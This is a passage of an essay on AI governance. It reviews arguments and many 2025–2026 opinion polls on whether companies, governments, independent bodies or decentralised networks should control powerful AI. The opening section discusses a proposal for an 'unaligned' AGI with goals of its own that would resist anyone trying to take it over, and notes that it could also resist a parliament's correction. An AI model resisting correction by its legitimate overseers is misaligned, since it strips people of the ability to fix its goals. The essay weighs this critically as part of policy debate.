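5. If liberal democracies allow AGI at all, they should aim for one that is "unaligned".

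"Unaligned" has a special sense here. An unaligned AGI would still promote human welfare and respect human rights, but it would have some goals of its own and would resist anyone who tried to take it over. People and the AGI would live in symbiosis, each benefiting from the other. The nearest existing models are institutions such as a constitutional court, or a university whose academic freedom protects it from politicians.

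The point about time is the strongest part of this argument. Even if the chance of disastrous abuse were only 1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach about 40% within 50 years. But an AGI with its own goals also brings a lasting danger. If those goals are slightly wrong, the resistance that stops a tyrant from taking it over could also stop a parliament from correcting it. Symbiosis may also fail once the AGI no longer needs anything from people. Capture remains possible earlier too, because somebody has to choose the AGI's goals and a faction could take over that choice.

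Obedient AI could strengthen rulers long before it reaches general intelligence. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, warn the people they are meant to arrest, or join a rival. Perfectly loyal machines would do none of these things. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) forecasts that AI will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years. Some critics conclude that AI safety research is a trap, because every method for making AI more controllable also makes it more useful to a tyrant.

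The obvious reply is that if nobody can control a powerful AI, the AI may end up with the power. Developers could take a middle course and build AI that follows legitimate instructions but refuses illegal ones, as a good soldier should. That would preserve some of the protection that human subordinates provide, although a ruler who controls the courts could change what counts as illegal. Open weights do little to prevent a government from replacing its soldiers with machines, whatever AI its citizens have on their laptops. The argument about subordinates is therefore a better reason to limit what governments may automate than to release weights.

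### Could concentrated power turn out well?

In 2026 some writers who fear an AI takeover began to argue that control by one person or a small group may be less dangerous than wide access. They think past rulers were cruel mainly because they were greedy, badly informed or afraid of losing power. Russian nobles, for example, exploited their serfs mostly for money, and many people died under communist dictatorships because officials lied about how much food there was. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have accurate information, no rivals to fear and almost unlimited wealth, and could make everyone else rich by giving up very little of it. Most people have some goodwill towards others, and on this view a secure ruler's goodwill could grow. One estimate puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%.

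That estimate is a guess, because no ruler has ever been so secure. The people who win a struggle for absolute power may also be worse than average, and nobody could remove a bad one. Even a 1% chance of a permanent, sadistic tyranny could outweigh a great deal of prosperity. And even if people lived comfortably, they would have lost the right to govern themselves, which many value for its own sake.

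The two sides disagree less about current AI than the arguments above suggest. Some defenders of concentrated power think that today's open-weight models probably make the world safer, but they want restrictions once AI can invent new weapons or build smarter AI without help. Buterin, on the other side, would accept a centrally imposed pause if AI came close to that point. Much of the remaining disagreement is about when the danger begins and who should be able to act on it.

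### Which premises evidence could settle

Several of the claims in this debate are empirical, and researchers could test some of them now:

| Claim | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Powerful people will get closed weights anyway | How often thieves obtain the weights of leading models, and whether the copies reach the public |
| Small groups can keep up with large data centres | The gap over several years between the best closed models and those that run on a home computer or on pooled machines |
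| Defence can keep pace with attack | Trials in which attackers and defenders use the same model, which are practical for computer security but dangerous for biology |
| Only local models can protect dissidents | Independent tests of private services, and records of what governments have obtained from companies |
| Tyrants are weaker because they need human subordinates | Comparisons of past coups and crackdowns in which soldiers obeyed with those in which they refused |
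| An AI can resist a takeover and still accept correction | Tests in which people give it both unlawful orders and legitimate changes to its goals |
| Secure rulers treat people better | How rulers behaved before and after they defeated their rivals, though none was ever completely secure |

Evidence can't settle how bad a dictatorship would be compared with human extinction. People who think a permanent dictatorship would be about as bad have a strong reason to spread AI widely, even at some risk of disaster. But if humanity could eventually recover from a dictatorship, and never from extinction, there is reason to accept a powerful controller that those people would refuse.

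## Surveys on whom people trust to control AI

The case for spreading AI widely starts from the fear that whoever controls it will abuse that power. Much of the public distrusts the likely controllers, especially in the United States. But the distrust pollsters find depends heavily on which controllers they name and what they ask people to trust those controllers to do.

### Companies and their leaders

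In February 2026, 59% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found even lower trust in businesses in general. Only 27% of respondents trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Some respondents may have been thinking of businesses that only use AI, such as an employer that sorts job applications with it, so this survey is a weaker guide to opinion about the companies that build AI.

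People distrust the individuals in charge at least as much. In Quinnipiac University Poll's national survey of September 2026, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll of November 13, measured how trustworthy people consider the leaders of major AI companies in general. Such ratings are a poor guide to how much power people would give those companies. Someone who thinks a chief executive is honest may still object to one private citizen deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release. Others may consider the same executive a liar but expect the company to understand AI better than a ministry would.

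On balance, Americans trust only themselves and those closest to them with AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net trust, the share who trust someone minus the share who don't. It was +16 for the respondents themselves, +7 for family members and +5 for friends, and negative for everyone else on the list, including AI companies and news organisations. These results don't clearly favour running open-weight models at home, because a company that releases a model's weights gives them to strangers too, and net trust was close to zero even for friends.

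### The government and the two parties

Even more people in the February survey, 67%, had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. That total had risen by only five points since 2024, but Gottfried and colleagues found that the two parties had changed places:

| Share with little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
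|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Each column includes independents who lean towards the party. A Democrat was president during the 2024 survey and a Republican during the 2026 one, so many respondents were probably judging the president more than the institution. Supporters of the governing party were also more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI in most of the 25 countries compared in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

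Democrats also lost confidence in companies, although elections don't change who runs those, and even in the technology itself. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in the summer of 2026. Among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. The researchers recruited the second survey's 5,154 respondents online, without random sampling. Party loyalty now seems to affect people's opinions about AI regardless of which controller they are asked about.

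Distrust that depends on who won the last election is a weak reason to want uncontrolled AI. A Democrat who lost confidence in federal regulation after 2024 may regain it after the next election, so they have more reason to want a different president than no regulator. But they may also realize that any power given to one party eventually passes to the other, and so prefer an agency with limited or divided powers.

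A change of president would not be enough to gain many people's trust. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 4 in 10 US adults trusted neither party on AI in late September 2026, while nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. The survey sampled 2,140 people from a panel designed to represent the population. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither party was.

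Polls differ on whether Americans distrust the government or the companies more. In the February survey, they distrusted the government more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported the opposite from a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October. It found that 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest on data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. The wording probably explains much of the difference. "US companies" can mean a local bank as well as Google, while "big tech" suggests a few very rich firms. The October question was also about data centres, which many people don't want near their homes.

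Pitlik and Kouba argue that people want more intervention when they trust the state more than they trust companies. If so, the February figures would predict weak support for AI rules and the October figures strong support. A clash between the state and a company, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic in 2026, tests more directly which of the two people would choose.

### When the list includes independent bodies

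Nearly half of Americans trusted no institution to manage AI's development and deployment, according to a YouGov poll of 1,275 adults conducted July 6–13, 2026, and reported in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. The institutions Axios names are small businesses, large technology companies, state and local elected officials, Congress and the Trump administration. None of these is independent of both business and elected politicians.

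The poll's sponsor, the Little Tech Association, had an interest in the result. It represents about 200 technology companies and wants to limit the power of their largest competitors. It has also urged the US government not to ban access to Chinese open-source models, which small companies can build on. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, concluded that Americans want "competition, not consolidation". The poll partly supports this, since 71% said the big companies had too much power. But nearly half the respondents did not trust small businesses to manage AI either, so distrust of large companies doesn't imply that people want many smaller ones to manage it instead.

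When Navigator Research asked people in October 2026 to choose up to three entities that they most trusted to regulate AI, only 17% trusted none of them:

| Most trusted to regulate AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
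| None of those listed | 17% |

The longer list explains part of the drop. Someone who thinks politicians are corrupt and companies are greedy had nobody to choose in July but could choose independent experts in October. If Navigator Research had left out the experts, the new agency and the international organisation, everyone who picked only from those three would have had to answer "none". Those people would need to make up 30% of the sample to bring the "none" share to about 47%, which is possible because at least 48% picked one or more of the three.

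The questions also differed. In July people could reject every institution as untrustworthy, while in October they had to say whom they trusted most. Someone who rates every institution 2 out of 10 for trustworthiness can still name the three least bad. Regulating AI is also narrower than managing its development and deployment, and people may trust an expert board to inspect AI models without wanting it to decide which ones to build. The two polls therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the independent bodies alone.

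People do seem to be drawn to independence itself. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that Americans trusted independent experts and nonprofits to ensure guardrails on AI more than they trusted technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials. Fathom is a US nonprofit that designs ways to govern AI, so it has a reason to look for demand for independent oversight, but it takes no money from corporations.

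A new federal agency may appeal to people partly because it has no record of missing disasters or hiring directors from the industry. Many people who distrust the existing government may put more hope in such an agency, although the same president and Congress would appoint its head and set its budget. Independent experts would face a similar problem once they had legal powers, because somebody would have to choose them, pay them and be able to dismiss them. If the president did all three, some of the 48% might change their minds.

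The October survey may also have left out people who are not registered to vote. Navigator Research's *Who Do Americans Trust* describes an earlier survey, from April 2026, for which the polling firm recruited 1,000 registered voters from an online panel that people join by choice, along with extra respondents from several groups. If the October sample was similar, the 17% could be too low for the adult population, because people who are not registered may well be more likely to trust nobody.

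### Trust in governments outside the United States

Americans were the least likely of people in 30 countries to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in those countries, conducted between March 21 and April 4, 2025. On average, 54% trusted their government to do this. Trust was lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%), and highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%). Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* adds that 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe.

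Pew's international survey from the same spring suggests more trust in many places. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January 8 and April 26, 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Poushter and colleagues report that a median of 55% across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% did, compared with 65% who trusted their government on AI in the Ipsos survey. In the United States, the figures were 44% and 31%.

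The surveys differed in wording as well as in samples, and people can trust their country while disliking its government. "Country" may bring to mind courts, civil servants and future governments, whereas "government" suggests the people now in office. The change of question probably explains most of the apparent 20-point rise in American distrust between spring 2025 and February 2026. In the earlier survey, 47% of Americans did not trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, and in the later one, 67% lacked confidence in the US government to do so. When Pew asked about confidence in the government in 2024, the figure was already 62%.

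Pew also asked about foreign powers. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), the medians across the 25 countries were:

| Power | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These answers follow people's general opinion of each power. In Turkey, for instance, 57% of those who viewed the United States favourably trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who viewed it unfavourably. Presumably few respondents knew much about American AI policy, so they probably relied on their feelings about the country instead.

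People who distrust one controller often trust another. Supporters of the German party Alternative for Germany were less likely than other Germans to trust the EU on AI (43% against 78%), but more likely to trust the United States. In Greece, only 22% trusted their own country to regulate AI, while around 40% trusted the EU. Greeks who trust only the EU have a reason to prefer EU control to national control. If a pollster had asked them only about the Greek government, they would have seemed likely to support uncontrolled AI.

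Worry about AI is also correlated with distrust. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. The gap was 35 percentage points in Greece. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to compare people who are equally worried.

### Handing control to an international body

Trust in the EU among people outside it is weak evidence that they would accept an international regulator. In the countries outside the EU, such as Kenya and Australia, a median of 48% trusted it on AI, but people there give up nothing by saying so, since the EU does not govern them. In the United States, 43% trusted the EU on AI, almost the same as the 44% who trusted their own country, but few of those Americans would expect the EU to overrule Congress.

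Fathom found that Americans' support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI) dropped sharply when the question made clear that the United States would have to cede control. Supporters of a treaty who cite only questions that don't mention this will overestimate how many people would back one.

The drop has at least two possible causes. Some people may fear that a hostile government would capture an international body. Others may trust the body but want their own country to stay ahead. Fathom's findings fit the second explanation better, because its respondents wanted safeguards but not at the expense of speed, control or American leadership. Slightly less than half of the adults in Ortutay and Sanders's report called competition with China a highly important aim for the government's AI policy, so the wish to stay ahead is common but far from universal. In either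 case, the people who withdrew their support could still want a strong national regulator.

### Fear of people and fear of AI

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

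This result does not clearly support the argument that capture is a greater danger than rogue AI, because "humans" includes a terrorist designing a virus, a gang running scams, a company manipulating its customers and a president spying on opponents. Fear of the terrorist and fear of the president favour opposite policies on access to powerful models. Pollsters could separate these fears by asking those who chose "humans" which humans they meant.

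Because the question forced a choice between two dangers, the result does not show that people are unworried about AI itself. In the same sample, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many of the 52% must fear both. They would have little reason to prefer an AI that no human commands, even if it could not be bribed.

### Do distrustful people want less control?

A few polls recorded the same people's views on both trust and rules, which makes it possible to limit how many distrustful people could oppose rules. Levels of trust alone can't show this. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 9% opposed a requirement that the companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. So at most 12% of the distrustful group could have opposed the standards. Every theory of regulation discussed earlier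 would predict this low opposition, because distrust of companies is a reason to restrain them.

In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's report, most people who distrusted the national government on data centres still wanted more regulation from it. The report found that 59% of respondents did not trust the government on data centres, while 78% thought it was doing too little to regulate them. Even if the other 22% all distrusted the government, that would leave 37 of every 59 distrustful people, or at least about 63%, who wanted it to do more.

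Distrustful people may still have wanted more regulation less often than other people did. The published totals would fit if 63% of the distrustful group and 100% of the rest wanted more regulation, in which case distrust went with less demand for control. They would also fit if 100% of the distrustful group and only 46% of the rest wanted it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, which would agree with Czeglédi's results for other industries. But they report only the total who distrust these companies (71%) and don't compare distrustful people with trusting people.

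The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the centre's earlier survey, which began in the same week as Pew's in February, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states in regulating AI. If the two February samples reflect the same population, at least 31% of Democrats (74 + 57 − 100) wanted the federal government to lead even though they doubted it would regulate AI effectively.

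Democrats thus have less confidence in the government than Republicans do, but want more regulation from it. This fits poorly with Pitlik and Kouba's account, because both parties had less confidence in the government than in companies, and by nearly the same margin (9 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans). It fits Czeglédi's account better, because Democrats also distrust companies more than Republicans do. However, Democrats favoured regulating business long before pollsters asked them about AI, and the most distrustful Democrats may want fewer rules than other Democrats do.

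Responses also differ depending on whether the question is about past or future regulation. Only 8% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had already done too much to regulate AI. But in a 2025 survey across all 50 states, cited by Stanford HAI, 27% thought federal regulation would go too far, and 41% thought it would not go far enough. Someone who fears regulatory capture may accept the few rules that exist but still fear a future agency. That person would be among the 27% but not the 8%, and only a survey that offers AI without rules as an option can show whether they would choose it.

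## Surveys that offer people no rules, a ban or decentralised AI

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US group that favours regulation, included the option of no rules in a survey of 1,007 likely voters. They came from online panels that people join by choice, and the margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

### No rules, safeguards or a ban

Respondents chose between two policies at a time and could also answer "not sure". AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions and these results:

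| Choice offered | Chose the stricter policy | Chose the looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% |
| Required or voluntary government review of new models | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

The ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research showed that such systems would be safe. "No regulation" would free the makers of AI models from any extra rules, but users would still be responsible for anything illegal they did with the models. So the 8% who chose this option did not necessarily want to abolish all legal limits, and some may have wanted something close to Howard's proposal.

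The wording favours safeguards. It presents them as a way to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control, but it mentions no benefits of having no regulation, such as faster medical research or less power for officials. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes these as questions "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the first three choices contains no counterargument.

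Several other questions in the poll do raise the fear of capture, so they are a better guide to how people respond to it. One described a bill to require safety tests and told respondents that opponents thought it would give the government too much control over AI development. 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. A plan for government experts to test models for national security risks had 59% support and 23% opposition when the question included critics' worry about government influence. Support was lowest, at 55%, for safety standards shared with other countries, where critics' objections included foreign governments' influence over US companies. All these objections also mentioned slower innovation or red tape, so it is unclear how many opponents feared government power itself.

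Support for looser policies also depended on what they were called. Like the accord that companies signed at the White House in September, voluntary review and company-led standards would leave AI without binding rules. Yet about three times as many people chose them as chose "no regulation". Some people who would never ask for AI without binding rules may therefore accept it if companies promise to test their own models.

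Support for no regulation rose from 8% to 17% when respondents could not choose safeguards. At least 9 of those 17 points came from people who had not chosen it when safeguards were available, so many of them were probably rejecting a ban. A poll that offered only a ban or no regulation would overestimate how many people want no rules. It would overestimate support for a ban even more, because that support was 63% without the safeguards option and 21% with it.

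The poll did not ask about trust in the government, but it did ask about the president. Among Democrats, 94% disapproved of the president's performance and 67% preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. At least 61% of Democrats (94 + 67 − 100) therefore wanted the federal government to set the standards even though they disapproved of its leader. Democrats were also less likely than Republicans to choose no regulation over a ban, by 11% to 24%. If distrust of the people in power made people favour having no rules, Democrats might be expected to choose no regulation more often than Republicans, although party loyalties could hide such an effect.

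Surveys by organisations with less at stake also find little demand for fewer rules. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in June and July, 8% said the government had done too much to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 68% said too little. Some of the 22% may want no rules and be content because there are few so far. Even if all of them wanted none, which is very unlikely, support for AI without rules would be 30%.

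### Stopping states from making rules

Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes federal legislation, and 14% were not sure. The institute adds the 20% and the 50% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% seem willing to give up state rules once federal rules exist, so the institute could equally add them to the 16% and conclude that 66% would accept preemption on some terms. Most people in either group would object if Congress blocked state laws without passing its own.

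Few people seem to favour regulation by the states for its own sake. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March who should lead AI regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

Support for preemption can also rise when a question gives a reason for it. A January 2026 poll by Morning Consult and the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project mentioned the aim of avoiding a patchwork of different rules. According to Briefly's *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, a summary of an Axios report, 24% favoured stopping states from passing AI laws and 57% wanted states to make their own. The 24% did not necessarily want uncontrolled AI, because someone can oppose fifty sets of rules and still accept a single set.

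### Suspicion of rules that companies write

People who fear regulatory capture often point out that large companies can use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults why AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry. Only 9% thought the main aim was to protect the public, while 43% thought it was to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Another 15% thought both aims were equally important, and 33% were not sure.

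In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system it found risky. At least 24% of adults (43 + 81 − 100) therefore suspected the companies of shaping rules for their own benefit and still wanted the government to have this power. They made up at least 56% of those who suspected the companies. The true share is probably higher, since it would be this low only if every opponent of the power also suspected the companies. The survey offered no neutral answer, which may have increased support.

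Verasight also published the answers by age, which allows a rough comparison between more and less suspicious groups:

| Age | Think companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves | Would let the government block a risky release |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 53% | 80% |
| 30–49 | 43% | 77% |
| 50–64 | 39% | 82% |
| 65 and over | 39% | 84% |

The youngest adults were 14 points more suspicious than the oldest but only 4 points less willing to give the government this power. Suspicion may not explain even that small gap, because young people were also less worried that humans might lose control of AI systems. Only 34% of those under 30 were very concerned about this, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

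People can suspect the companies' motives without expecting anyone to capture the government. For example, a person may think OpenAI writes self-serving proposals but trust officials to reject them. The survey had no question about what respondents would want if they expected officials to give in.

Two surveys from the autumn of 2026 come closer to answering the question, because they measured distrust of politicians or the government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 76% of respondents to the University of Southern California's October survey said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, almost as many as said the same about data centres. So at least about 6 in 10 of those who did not trust the government at all on data centres wanted it to do more about AI, as did at least about two-thirds of those who did not trust big technology companies. Daily users of AI were almost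 as likely to want the government to do more (73%) as people who never used it (76%).

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that only 31% of adults in the late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC approved of the president's handling of AI. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither political party on AI, and about 80% wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI. Therefore, at least about half of those who trusted neither party, or 19% of all adults, also wanted human control to be a high priority. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted this, although 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

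However, respondents could rate every aim as important. Similar shares of both parties also gave high priority to promoting innovation. Someone who values human control, innovation and freedom from officials has to choose between them only when a question offers policies that trade one for another.

### The poll in favour of decentralised AI

The best-known survey evidence for spreading AI widely comes from a company with money invested in the idea. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,036 US adults online between April 21 and 25, 2025, for the Digital Currency Group, a cryptocurrency investor known as DCG. Its press release and a column the company published as CoinDesk's *Want Americans to Trust AI?* (2025) report these results:

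| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Decentralised AI is more beneficial to society overall than centralised AI | 77% |
| Decentralised AI is more supportive of innovation and progress | 75% |
| AI would benefit more people if a few big companies did not control it | 74% |
| Decentralised AI is more secure for personal data | 71% |
| AI is becoming as essential as the internet and should be accessible "without heavy regulation" | 59% |
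| Prefer decentralised AI to centralised AI (voters only) | 56% |

Few people in 2025 could have explained decentralised AI, so the answers depended heavily on what the pollster told them. According to a footnote in the press release, respondents saw "blinded descriptions" of the two kinds of AI, which probably means descriptions without the names. The press release does not include these descriptions. DCG's own definitions are flattering. The column describes AI that puts "power in the hands of users, not corporations", and the press release adds wider access, transparency and privacy. Neither definition includes the risk that a system with no single owner may be impossible to switch off. If respondents read anything similar, many of them may have said decentralised AI would be better for privacy and innovation simply because it was described to them as private and open.

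DCG and its subsidiary Yuma own TAO, the token of Bittensor, a decentralised AI network that rewards people who contribute models, data or computing power. DCG would gain if demand for the token rose, and it named Bittensor in its press release as an example of the technology that the public favours. DCG disclosed these holdings in both publications. It released the results alongside a two-day event that brought companies from its portfolio together with lawmakers in Washington.

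In the same sample, 65% did not trust elected officials to steer AI's development, which is some of the distrust that the hypothesis requires. Since 74% thought AI would benefit more people outside the control of a few big companies, at least 39% held both views. But DCG's publications do not compare support for decentralised AI among people who trusted officials and people who didn't, so it may have been equally popular with both.

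The 59% who agreed that AI should be accessible "without heavy regulation" come closest to rejecting control. But the statement they were shown combines three ideas: that AI is becoming essential, that the public should have access to it, and that regulation should not be heavy. Someone who agreed with the first two might overlook the third or interpret it as support for light rules. For instance, a person who wants safety tests for the few most powerful models and no rules for ordinary chatbots could agree with the statement.

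### What happened when people could say they didn't know

A year later The Harris Poll asked a related question for the same sponsor, and support for decentralisation was much lower. The Harris Poll's *The Voter Mandate* (2026) gives the answers of 1,874 registered voters, interviewed in May, about how they would be most comfortable having their data processed:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A network in which no single company controls the data | 31% |
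| A single company or platform that manages and processes the data | 26% |
| No preference | 15% |
| Not familiar enough with these approaches to say | 27% |

The question was about personal data in general, so it does not repeat the 2025 poll. Still, 71% of adults in that poll rated decentralised AI as more secure for personal data after reading a description, whereas 42% of voters in this one said that they had no preference or didn't know enough when given those options. Among those who chose, 54% preferred the network, close to the 56% of voters who preferred decentralised AI in 2025. Both polls could therefore reflect the same slight preference, and the descriptions could explain the larger majorities in 2025.

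Distrust of AI companies does not seem to be enough to make people want decentralised systems. Only 24% of voters trusted AI companies to handle their data responsibly. Even if everyone who chose the network came from the other 76%, they would make up only 41% of that group. Some of the rest may have been thinking of a bank, since 51% trusted banks with their data. DCG (2026) left the question about networks out of its press release on the poll, which focused on cryptocurrency and privacy.

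### Fewer rules or fewer powerful companies

The AI Policy Institute asked whether AI should have binding rules, while DCG asked whether a few companies should control it. People can combine their answers in four ways:

| | Binding safety rules | No binding safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies control AI | Regulated companies | Companies that set their own rules |
| Many independent parties control AI | A regulated market of small developers | AI that nobody can restrict |

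If both polls described the same population, at least 53% of people (78 + 75 − 100) would prefer mandatory safeguards to no regulation and also think decentralised AI is better for innovation. They would be asking for many developers who all follow safety rules. Inspectors can enforce rules on thousands of competing restaurants because they can close any of them. They couldn't do the same with an AI model that anyone can copy and alter, since shutting down one copy would leave the others running. People who want both safety rules and decentralisation may not have noticed this difficulty, which neither poll mentioned.

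People often want the government to break up concentrated power. Axios reports that in the July poll for the Little Tech Association, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies, and only 3% were opposed. Antitrust laws let authorities stop mergers or split up companies that abuse their dominance, so they use state power to spread economic power. The poll also found that 67% supported efforts to strengthen these laws, which would give the authorities more power.

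Concern about concentrated power can also lead people to oppose building advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. After reading a description of AI that far exceeds human abilities, 65% said that the concentration of power in whoever creates it was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. The survey did not offer widely shared AI as a way to avoid concentrating power, so it is unclear how many people would have accepted a greater risk of uncontrollable AI in exchange.

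Respondents in that survey rated each approach to development separately, so they could support conflicting policies. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few of them supported both. Unrestricted development had 39% support both among people who use AI daily and among people who scored low on a test of what AI can do.

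The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February about both uncontrolled AI and concentrated power. In one question, 77% preferred a statement that AI must stay under human control and have a dependable off-switch, while 11% preferred a statement that AI should run with more independence. In the next, 69% preferred a statement that AI must not "concentrate control in a few hands", while 16% preferred one that accepted concentration for the sake of faster progress. At least 46% (77 + 69 − 100) therefore wanted both human control and widely shared power. The pollsters did not ask respondents which of the two they would give up.

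These questions also combined several ideas. The statement against concentration was that the public, and not only executives or officials, should guide big decisions about AI. A person who wanted a referendum on AI and a person who wanted every model free to download would both have chosen it. The statement in favour of concentration included opposition to heavy use of antitrust law, and few people oppose using that law against technology companies.

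No independent pollster seems to have asked a national sample whether companies should release the weights of their most powerful models. The Little Tech Association had lobbied for access to open models, but Axios reported no results on them from the group's poll.

The nearest evidence gives little reason to expect strong support for open weights. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters which goal mattered more, 71% chose keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, and 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Enemies can download published weights as easily as anyone else. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", which nobody can provide for copies on strangers' computers. But neither question mentioned open weights or the danger of concentrated power, and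 a majority might favour open weights if a question presented them as protection against a handful of billionaires.

### A question that would force the choice

To learn whether fear of capture outweighs fear of losing control, a pollster has to describe both dangers and let people choose between them. The question could be:

*Future AI models may speed up medical research but also help people to build weapons. Who should be able to run the most powerful ones?*

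1. *Anyone who wants to. This would make it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else, but nobody could switch off every copy of a dangerous model.*
2. *A few companies that a government agency approves. The agency could have a dangerous model switched off, but anyone who took over the agency would gain great power over other people.*
3. *Nobody, until researchers show that such models are safe. This would avoid both dangers for now, but patients would wait longer for new treatments.*
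4. *Not sure.*

A random half of the sample would see one more answer, in which two independent bodies must agree before anyone uses the agency's powers. The answer would include the drawback that the bodies might act too slowly in an emergency. Independent experts came first in Navigator Research's ranking of possible regulators, so an expert board would be a natural choice for one of the bodies.

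Comparing the two halves would show how many people choose open access as a hedge. Suppose 30% of distrustful people choose "anyone" when the only possible controller is a single agency, but 20% do when they can also choose divided control. About a third of the support for open access would then come from people who prefer a controller that is harder to capture. If the share stayed at 30%, the supporters would probably want open access for its own sake or distrust any institution. With 2,000 respondents, 60% of them distrustful, a drop of about 5 points or more would be unlikely to be due to chance.

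A random half of respondents should answer questions about trust and worry before this one, and the rest afterwards, to show whether question order affects the results. The order of the answer options should also vary. Another version of the question could replace "anyone who wants to" with a network of many independent operators, because people may prefer a cooperative network to strangers running powerful AI at home.

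### Public ownership of AI companies

People who distrust AI companies can also seek more public control by demanding a public stake in them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock to a public fund. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in those companies.

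Verasight asked about the plan in June 2026, using two versions of the question. Support was 69% among the 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64% among the 841 who read Sanders's name. A 5-point gap between samples of this size could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the name reduced support. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave only the higher figure and attributed it to the whole sample of 1,690.

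A CNBC poll, reported by Opinion Today (2026) in July, found much less support for public ownership. Only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies, while 49% thought it wasn't and 32% were undecided. Verasight's lack of an undecided option can't explain the whole difference, because support in CNBC's poll would have reached only 51% even if every undecided voter had said yes.

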